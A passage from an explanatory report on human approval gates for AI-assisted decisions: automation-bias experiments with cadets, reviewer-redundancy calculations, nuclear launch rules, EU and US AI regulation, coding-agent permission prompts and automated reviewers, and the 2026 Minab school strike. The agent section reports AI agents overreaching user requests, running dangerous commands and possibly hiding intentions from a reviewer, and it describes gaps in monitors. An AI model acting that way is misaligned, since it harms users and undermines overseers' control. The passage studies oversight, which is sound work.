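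The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of their rounds compared with 45.1%. Rejecting correct advice can also kill people. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

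Those last percentages probably include many people who did nothing wrong. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, about the number expected if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice. The AI would have been right in about half of these. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so a cadet who kept a right answer after the AI agreed with it would have counted as rejecting the AI.

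The same way of counting may understate the cadets' advantage. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If each group was as accurate in the main task as in practice, wrong advice overturned roughly 10% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's.

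The practice scores also suggest a more ordinary explanation than military training. A score of 52% is close to guessing, so many members of the public may not have understood the task or tried very hard. The cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are only a rough measure of skill or effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a wider review of experiments, fits this explanation. In it, nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine used online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work.

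This is fairly good news for armed forces, whose analysts know their subject and care about the result. It also casts doubt on whether experiments on the public, including Holbrook's, predict how officers would behave. It is unclear what made the cadets different. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and decision-making helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Neither background in AI nor trust in it significantly predicted who would make errors.

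Another problem is that the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had given millions of people practice with software that makes plausible mistakes. The researchers reply that recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. Even if they are right, using chatbots could teach people to doubt a confident answer. Repeating the survey with young civilians now would show how much of the gap remains.

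Even if the gap is entirely real, it is weak evidence of how a targeting cell would behave in wartime. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and mistakes had no consequences. The cadets were about 23 years old and had not yet commanded troops. They answered alone, with no commander asking for more targets, and nobody senior or junior had already approved the answer in front of them. Officers with decades of experience might do better, or they might have firmer habits of trusting the systems they grew up with. Kahn and colleagues call for tests of more senior officers, sergeants and other branches of the armed forces.

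The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, which should have encouraged people to check it. Israeli intelligence staff, by contrast, judged that Lavender was right in 90% of the cases they sampled. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Cadets who resist an AI that is often wrong might check a more accurate one less and miss its rare mistakes.

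The experiment also did not test errors of omission, which happen when people overlook something because the software raised no alert. A clinic missing from a no-strike list could cause such an error. An organisation can also require its staff to trust a system more than it deserves, even if they would easily pass the aircraft test. This may have been true of the Israeli officers who had sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists.

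### Cadets and moral advice

A field study of US military cadets suggests their judgement is less firm. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre, where an assistant helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a talking robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they chose among five ways to divide millions of deaths between soldiers and civilians.

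After the 62 cadets made their first choice, the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answer. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more people died in total, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

Cadets changed their first answer about as often for the robot (49%) as for the human (48%). So the result is evidence of deference to advisers in general, and replacing the software with a human assistant wouldn't have helped. Some cadets may also have changed their answers only because the researchers asked them again. The study still complements the aircraft experiment, because cadets can't look up the right number of civilian deaths in a guide as they can the shape of a wing. Judging whether a strike's harm to civilians would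 be excessive is more like choosing that number than checking a wing's shape.

### Whether more signatures help

A strike often needs the agreement of several people, such as an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, in the hope that one will notice what another missed. Suppose that n reviewers check a recommendation and that each independently catches a given error with probability d. The chance that the error gets past all of them is

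(1 − d)^n

Three reviewers who each catch 50% of errors would let through 12.5% of them (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The 50% rate is illustrative and does not come from any real approval chain.

The formula assumes that people check as carefully in a group as they do alone. Psychologists have long known that they may not. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others do it with them, an effect called social loafing.

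Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, tested whether this also happens when people monitor machines. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants handled several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system, either alone or with a partner. Participants who had a partner and expected the experimenters to judge only the team's result made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners found no more failures than one person working alone. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

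Pairs should have outperformed individuals even with each member loafing by a quarter. If someone working alone finds 60% of failures, two people who each find 45% should together find about 70%, provided that one person's misses are unrelated to the other's. The pairs' poor result suggests that partners often missed the same failures, or that individuals were already finding nearly all of them. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest gain.

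Approvers in a chain of command usually act one after another, and the evidence on this is more encouraging. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search 320 cloudy images for a rare letter E, a task that imitates reading breast X-rays. In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked, and neither reduced their effort. People working alone found about 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the roughly 64% expected from two people working independently.

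In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but actually came from a script. The script was perfect for the first three-quarters of the images and then missed every letter. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, less than the first inspectors' 8.9 seconds but almost as long as the 7.6 seconds spent by people working alone. For the last quarter of the images, Cymek combined first and second inspectors' results into team scores. The teams found 67% of the letters, compared with 36% for individuals.

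Busier people seem to slacken more. In earlier laboratory work on chemical production, which Cymek summarises, participants did three tasks at once. Those who saw a reliable first inspector's ratings cut their own checking substantially, while those who saw no ratings kept up their effort. A senior officer approving strikes resembles the busy second inspector, with several other duties and a file that junior staff have already passed. Rank may add to the problem, since people interviewed about double-checking drug doses in hospitals said staff tend to defer to authority and skip checks when time is short. Even so, pairs in the chemical production experiments found more faults than one person did.

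If loafing became severe, adding reviewers could let more errors through. Three people who each caught only 20% of errors would together miss 51%, slightly more than one attentive reviewer who catches half. That is a much steeper decline than the one in the 2018 experiment. If three reviewers who would each catch 50% alone caught a quarter fewer errors when working together, they would miss about 24%, still far fewer than one person would.

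Errors that none of the reviewers can see are a harder problem. Suppose that 40% of errors are in data that all three reviewers share, such as an old map or a wrong database entry, and can't be detected from the file. Three attentive reviewers would then miss all of those and 12.5% of the rest, or 47.5% of all errors.

| Reviewers | Chance that each catches a visible error | Errors let through if all are visible | Errors let through if 40% are invisible to everyone |
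|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 24.4% | 54.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 51.2% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 40.1% |

Going from three attentive reviewers to ten almost eliminates errors that are visible in the material they review, but does nothing about errors that aren't. Before the Hawija strike, for instance, another officer reading the collateral damage estimate would have seen the same zero. Adding one person with a separate source of information could help more than adding seven reviewers who read the same material.

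Reviewers who use the same software can also learn the same errors from it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with help from an AI that made a consistent mistake. After the researchers took the AI away, people who had used it kept making that mistake and extended it to ambiguous images. A commander who asks an analyst experienced with the software to check its work by hand may therefore get a less independent opinion than expected.

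Adding reviewers also leads to more rejections of sound recommendations. If each of three people wrongly refuses 5% of sound recommendations, at least one will object to about 14% of them. Cymek's pairs raised more false alarms than individuals in both experiments, though false alarms were rare. She concludes that double checks make most sense where individuals miss a lot and a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. People most concerned about killing civilians will say that air strikes fit this description, while those most concerned that an enemy will escape and kill others will be less sure.

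### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that requiring a human to oversee an algorithm can do harm. He examined 41 policies that prescribed such oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it. He also argued that, by offering a safeguard that doesn't work, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial systems. When something goes wrong, the person who approved the output can be blamed even if those who built or bought the software were mainly at fault.

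Green wrote about civilian government, but the argument applies fairly well to strikes. A military that says people make every decision makes a claim about safety as well as responsibility. If its officers spend 20 seconds on each name, they take on the responsibility without adding much safety. The claim may also quiet objections that would otherwise have stopped the military from using the software.

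The main reply is that people can learn to oversee machines better and that designers can make oversight easier. Kahn and colleagues offer the cadets as a hopeful example. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which Kahn co-wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends standards for how well users must understand a system. It also compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and finds that the interface contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Training alone is therefore unlikely to be enough.

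Experimenters have tried some remedies. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* describes earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. But this extra step takes time, and experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to good advice. In the 2018 monitoring experiment, feedback on individual performance restored the benefit of having a second person. Such feedback is harder to give in war, where the truth about a strike may take months to emerge or never come out.

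These results weaken Green's first objection, because they show that some people, on some tasks, catch a fair share of a machine's errors, and that working conditions affect how many they catch. The results don't answer his second objection, because a government can still point to a human approver without creating the conditions in which approvers do well. Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would also have a say before the agency adopted the system.

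Armed forces could collect such evidence without risking anyone's life. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, mainly because screeners miss fewer real threats when they see threats more often. A military could plant false targets in exercises that match the pace of war and the information approvers would have, then count how many they catch. This would measure d, at least for the kinds of error the testers planted.

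## The same design in nuclear launch, public services and AI agents, to 2026

Approval gates also apply to nuclear weapons, government decisions about individuals, and the work of AI agents. One developer has already run a planted-error test for AI agents, and armed forces could use the same kind of test. No such test could reveal much about the most important decision involving nuclear weapons.

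### Two people to handle the weapon, one to order its use

Two separate gates control US nuclear weapons. The first is the two-person rule, under which nobody may work on a weapon alone. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the rule is meant to stop one person from making a mistake or acting without authorisation. Missile crews, for example, have to turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both.

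The U.S. Air Force requires both members of a two-person team to hold a certificate of reliability, know the safety rules for the task and be able to spot a wrong step promptly, so the second person must be able to check the work as well as witness it. The rule covers any task involving a nuclear weapon or certain critical parts, so nobody has to estimate the potential harm to decide which approval tier a task belongs in.

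No unauthorised US nuclear launch is known to have happened, but the wider system of checks has failed in other ways. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake. Several crews in turn should have checked the missiles, but each skipped the check or did only part of it. Requiring a second person, though good protection against a saboteur, is much less effective when the whole unit shares a bad habit.

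The second gate is the order to launch, a decision the president makes alone. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) requires safeguards against deliberate arming or launch, except when use is properly ordered. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the president can ask senior military leaders for advice, but they must then transmit and carry out the order.

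The Congressional Research Service considers this power inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948. On either view, a president could require a second signature, but Congress would find it harder to do so if the power comes from the Constitution.

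An AFP report on SpaceWar describes the steps. The president would normally consult the military chiefs, choose from the attack options in a briefcase called the football, and use a card of codes to prove their identity. An officer at Strategic Command would confirm that the order came from the president. A land-based missile could launch as little as two minutes after the order, and a submarine's missile after 15. Officers have a duty to refuse an unlawful order, but in those minutes they check that it is genuine and have little time or information to judge whether it is lawful or wise.

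Supporters of sole authority argue that getting a second approval could take too long, since a missile takes only about 30 minutes to fly between continents. The argument is serious for retaliation under attack, but much weaker for a first strike, which a president could consider for weeks. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before a first strike.

No president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so the closest evidence comes from false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov's expectation about the size of an attack didn't depend on the satellites, and an officer who knew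 only what was on the screen might have passed the warning on.

### AI advice on whether to go to war

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. That law is a firmer commitment than Biden's 2024 framework on AI in national security, which also barred agencies from removing the human from the loop, because Donald Trump rescinded the framework's parent memorandum in June 2026.

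Outsiders can't verify any of these promises, and some still allow AI a large role. Biden and Xi's promise covers only the decision itself, so a country could keep it while software detected the attack, estimated its size and ranked the possible responses. The American promise of 2022 also covers the information that reaches the president.

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) considers software that would do the work of senior analysts by predicting what an adversary will do and recommending whether to use force at all. It focuses on integrators, the people who fit a system into an existing organisation. Integrators have to tell developers what political leaders need and explain the software's output to those leaders. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame the design or the user and overlook the integrators.

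The article compares this software with secret codes. A code has a clear purpose, and it has failed if the enemy reads the messages and acts on them. In 1943 the Japanese trusted their codes enough to transmit Admiral Yamamoto's full flight itinerary, and the Americans decrypted it and shot down his plane. Advice about starting a war can't be tested this way. A government that strikes first because software interpreted troop movements as preparation for an invasion will never learn whether the invasion would have come.

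Müller and colleagues also point out that each decision to go to war typically involves a new enemy, which makes experience from earlier wars less useful. They make a conceptual argument without experiments, but they identify a real obstacle to testing. A targeting staff can plant false targets in an exercise, but nobody has 50 comparable crises with known right answers for testing decisions to go to war.

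### European and American rules for public services

The European Union's AI Act sets a system's risk tier by its use. High-risk uses include deciding who receives welfare benefits, sorting job applicants and identifying people by their faces. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The organisation using the software must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

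A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are likely to be the main users of such systems, so this exception could be very large. The rule also leaves out systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

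Two separate checks should catch more mistakes than one, but officers who compare the same blurred image with the same database photo may well make the same mistake.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the regulation took effect on 27 July, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for these uses as 2 December 2027. There is therefore no record yet of how well the two-person check works. The act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

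US federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety (quoted in part in Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*). Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them and provide human oversight. They had 365 days to document this, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so the deadline passed in April 2026.

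An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the requirements for a particular use after determining in writing that meeting them would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency must track its waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly, as *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* notes.

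This is a better waiver than the Pentagon's for autonomous weapons, which has no test of urgency. Its weakness is that the same officer is supposed to promote AI within the agency, and so may be quick to judge an impediment unacceptable. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* summarises the memorandum as an instruction to prioritise innovation, governance and public trust and remove bureaucratic barriers.

### Polish job centres and the score nobody changed

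In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software calculated a score that determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, classed as the hardest to place, qualified for the least help.

Clerks could change the profile if they thought it was wrong, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to government figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published in 2015. The group's explanations included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

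A low rate of changes could also mean that the scores were usually right, or that clerks sometimes adjusted the answers beforehand. But unlike many people who approve strikes, the clerks sat with the person affected, who could explain their circumstances. They still rarely made changes, which suggests that information alone is not enough to get people to overrule a system if their organisation makes disagreement slow or risky. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

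### How AI agents ask for permission

A coding agent can edit files, run commands and send data over the internet. Many agents show a permission prompt before some of these actions, which the user can approve or refuse. Claude Code, for example, originally asked before changing a file or running most commands, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. The same user usually decides at every risk tier and has nobody more senior to consult.

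*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how developers sort an AI agent's actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. Rules block the most dangerous actions and automatically allow the safest ones, while a person decides on the rest.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version of this design with three tiers. The first covers reading and searching, which change nothing. The second covers edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and undo with version control. Everything else, including most commands and anything that affects files or services outside the project, goes to a reviewer. The reviewer is most likely to block actions such as deleting shared data, sending private information elsewhere and switching off monitoring.

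Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of prompts by that article's count and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high rate is by itself weak evidence of inattention, because if only one request in 500 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.8% of them. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this isn't a good measure of how carefully they look for danger.

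### What frequent prompts do to attention

The planted-error test is much better evidence. Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

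The likely explanation is that nearly every request is harmless, so approving becomes a habit. Refusing also means stopping work to investigate, usually without finding a problem. A user who approves something harmful may not find out until much later, if at all.

The prompts often make careful checking difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned the prompts off, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

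Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. People in other experiments did better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and took about eight seconds per action.

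Some of their approvals were probably deliberate. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few would mind. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow each category, forbid it or have the assistant ask, and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the request, and overall the group blocked only about 40% of such actions. Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, and people may make it less carefully when it comes.

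*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval prompts help. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file, and the request looks fine unless the user knows that the file contains the full invoices. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, and 24% with one that repeated the user's original instruction, listed the earlier steps and stated their combined effect.

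Most of the improvement came from simply having the information, since a plain chronological log already cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%. With only 80 participants, the further drop with the better prompt could have been due to chance. Participants took twice as long to answer the better prompt as the ordinary one (33 seconds against 16) and approved slightly fewer safe requests. Developers could use the better prompt for a few important decisions a day, but not for hundreds.

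### What replaced the prompts in 2025 and 2026

Developers first reduced approval prompts by restricting what an agent could reach. A sandbox sets technical limits on which files an agent can change and which internet addresses it can contact, and the agent can work within those limits without asking. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut prompts by 84% in its own use. OpenAI likewise separates the technical limits on its agent Codex from the rules for when it must ask for approval.

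Another way to reduce fatigue, listed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), is to approve a whole plan instead of each step. This resembles Trump's 2017 country plans for strikes outside war zones and has the same drawback, because the person who approves the plan doesn't see the details.

The larger change came in 2026, when developers began using a second AI model instead of the user as the ordinary reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system for Codex. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent then found a safer way to do four of the refused actions and stopped to ask a person about the other three. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes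 and McPeak) describes a similar reviewer for the coding tool Cursor.

| Agent | What runs without review | What happens to the rest | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reading, searching and edits inside the project | A second model allows or blocks it; three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in the user | Blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to testers |
| Codex | Actions inside the sandbox | A separate agent approves about 99% | Stops for a person about 200 times less often; refused 90% of invented cases in which the agent went too far |
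| Cursor | Commands on an approved list or inside a sandbox | A small model blocks about 4% | About 7% of chats have at least one interruption |

Automated review became the default for new Cursor users and, from August 2026, for most individual and team users of Claude Code. These products now escalate to a person only what the software can't resolve.

In Anthropic's test, the software blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, so keeping them as well would have added little. Their overall catch rate was 13.6%, so the commands that got past the software also tended to look harmless to people.

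All these figures come from companies testing their own products, and some are less favourable. In Anthropic's test of an earlier version, the software missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

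Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% with automated review. But users choose the mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security and isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and automated review that they could do little to control or understand. Someone who never wants an agent to read their bank records may have trouble making sure the reviewer has that instruction.

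Some users supervise AI agents without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring. They might also interrupt more because, with approval prompts turned off, they have no other way to object.

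### How these decisions differ from air strikes

Interrupting an agent works well if someone can undo what it has already done. In Anthropic's study of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though the company's own model made that judgement. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. A benefits office can repay money it wrongly withheld, although it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Nobody can reverse a strike after impact, which is a strong reason not to use automated reviewers' success elsewhere as an argument for having them review strikes. Even for software, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

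People affected by a civilian decision can also challenge it. The US memorandum directs agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and the EU's AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of some decisions. An appeal brings in the person who knows whether the record is right. Unemployed Poles had no proper way to contest their profile, which may partly explain why so few profiles changed. People in a building that a military is about to bomb can't correct the military's file on them, and their relatives can at best seek compensation afterwards.

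An organisation also learns of some of its mistakes through appeals, but people who wrongly receive a benefit rarely complain. Programmers learn faster, because a bad change often breaks something within minutes and developers can plant dangerous commands as tests at any time. After a strike, the evidence may be under rubble in territory the attacker doesn't control, so armed forces have to investigate deliberately to learn whom they killed.

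## The war with Iran and the Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, in the opening hour of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab while children were in class. The conditions should have suited the US approval chain, because the building couldn't move, staff had planned the attack in advance, and commercial satellite images had shown signs of a school for almost eight years.

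Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the two most detailed counts. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Amnesty International also puts the toll at 156. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News. Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175 people died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. The UN mission's figure seems the most reliable because it comes from independent investigators and nearly matches the prosecutor's itemised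 count.

### What the United States has acknowledged

Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* reports that Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and later said he would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation. An unnamed US official said in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) that by 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation.

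On 19 May Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end". According to Shalev, he also conceded that the investigation had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. This appears to be the closest the government has come to a public admission. AP reported in September that the administration had still not directly accepted responsibility.

In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Representative Jason Crow had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to give a release date by 26 October, but there was still no sign of the findings in early December. Most of what outsiders know about the approval of this target therefore comes from unnamed officials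 who spoke to journalists.

### How a school stayed on file as a military building

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It still lay inside the same walled compound, according to an AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). More than 30 schools in Iran share its name and serve families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. These ties explain why the school stood so close to a base, but they don't make children lawful targets.

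The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a new fence went up between 2013 and 2016, separating the building from the base. The watchtowers near it disappeared and three public entrances opened. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database.

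The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Old data had also been a problem in the mid-2010s, when some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

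The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both MIDB and MARS. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that when the agency sent Central Command data on the school building, the "target coding" labelled it a military target. Investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command. Asked about the databases' flaws, an agency spokesperson said in general terms that its analysts work thoroughly.

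At Kunduz in 2015, the no-strike list correctly included the hospital, but the list never reached the aircraft. At Minab, the analyst's correct information also never reached the official database. The military needed a way to get an analyst's correction to every copy of the record, or at least to block use of the old entry until someone resolved the disagreement. More careful observation would not have fixed the problem, because somebody had already observed the change.

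### The checks before the attack

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, draws on interviews with former military leaders to describe how the target was probably selected and reviewed. It would have been a deliberate target on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. Human reviewers would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare satellite images from different dates. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison.

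Albergotti argues that reviewers with old images had little reason to doubt the file, but even those images may have shown signs of a school. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, and an image from 2018 already showed the painted walls and a football pitch. If both reports are right, the reviewers may have had a poor-quality image, or they may have seen what the label led them to expect, as the strike cell in Kabul did in 2021.

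Target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence, might have exposed the error, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for this building. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before strikes on the first day of a new campaign. That is an opinion about normal practice, so it remains possible either that nobody requested the check or that specialists carried it out and approved the school as a target.

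The second possibility is plausible because the Defense Intelligence Agency takes part in vetting and had also supplied the faulty label. An agency that checks its own label against its own database will find that they match. Other agencies might have found the 2019 entry, but only if they had access to the right tool and thought to search it.

In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for reasons of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* adds that senior officers received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted".

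If the sources are right, the system did detect that the intelligence was old, and people chose to go ahead anyway. Their account also fits the pace of the campaign. Five reviewers working around the clock for the last 48 hours before the war would have had about 14 minutes for each of the first day's roughly 1,000 targets, although staff had prepared many of the files long before.

Fourteen minutes would have been enough to identify this school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, and an internet search could also have found it. The shortage of time also can't explain why the database was wrong for years before the war, though it may explain why nobody stopped to resolve a warning that applied to what looked like an ordinary military building.

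Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A shortage of experienced targeteers could help explain why repeated reviews missed the same error, though Shanahan was describing the profession as a whole and not the staff who handled Minab.

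The people who carry out a strike can serve as the last check only if they can see the target. The crew that launches a Tomahawk at fixed coordinates is normally far away and cannot see who is entering the building. The decision at Minab therefore depended almost entirely on the file and on any recent images that Central Command had requested.

### Why a casualty threshold could not catch the error

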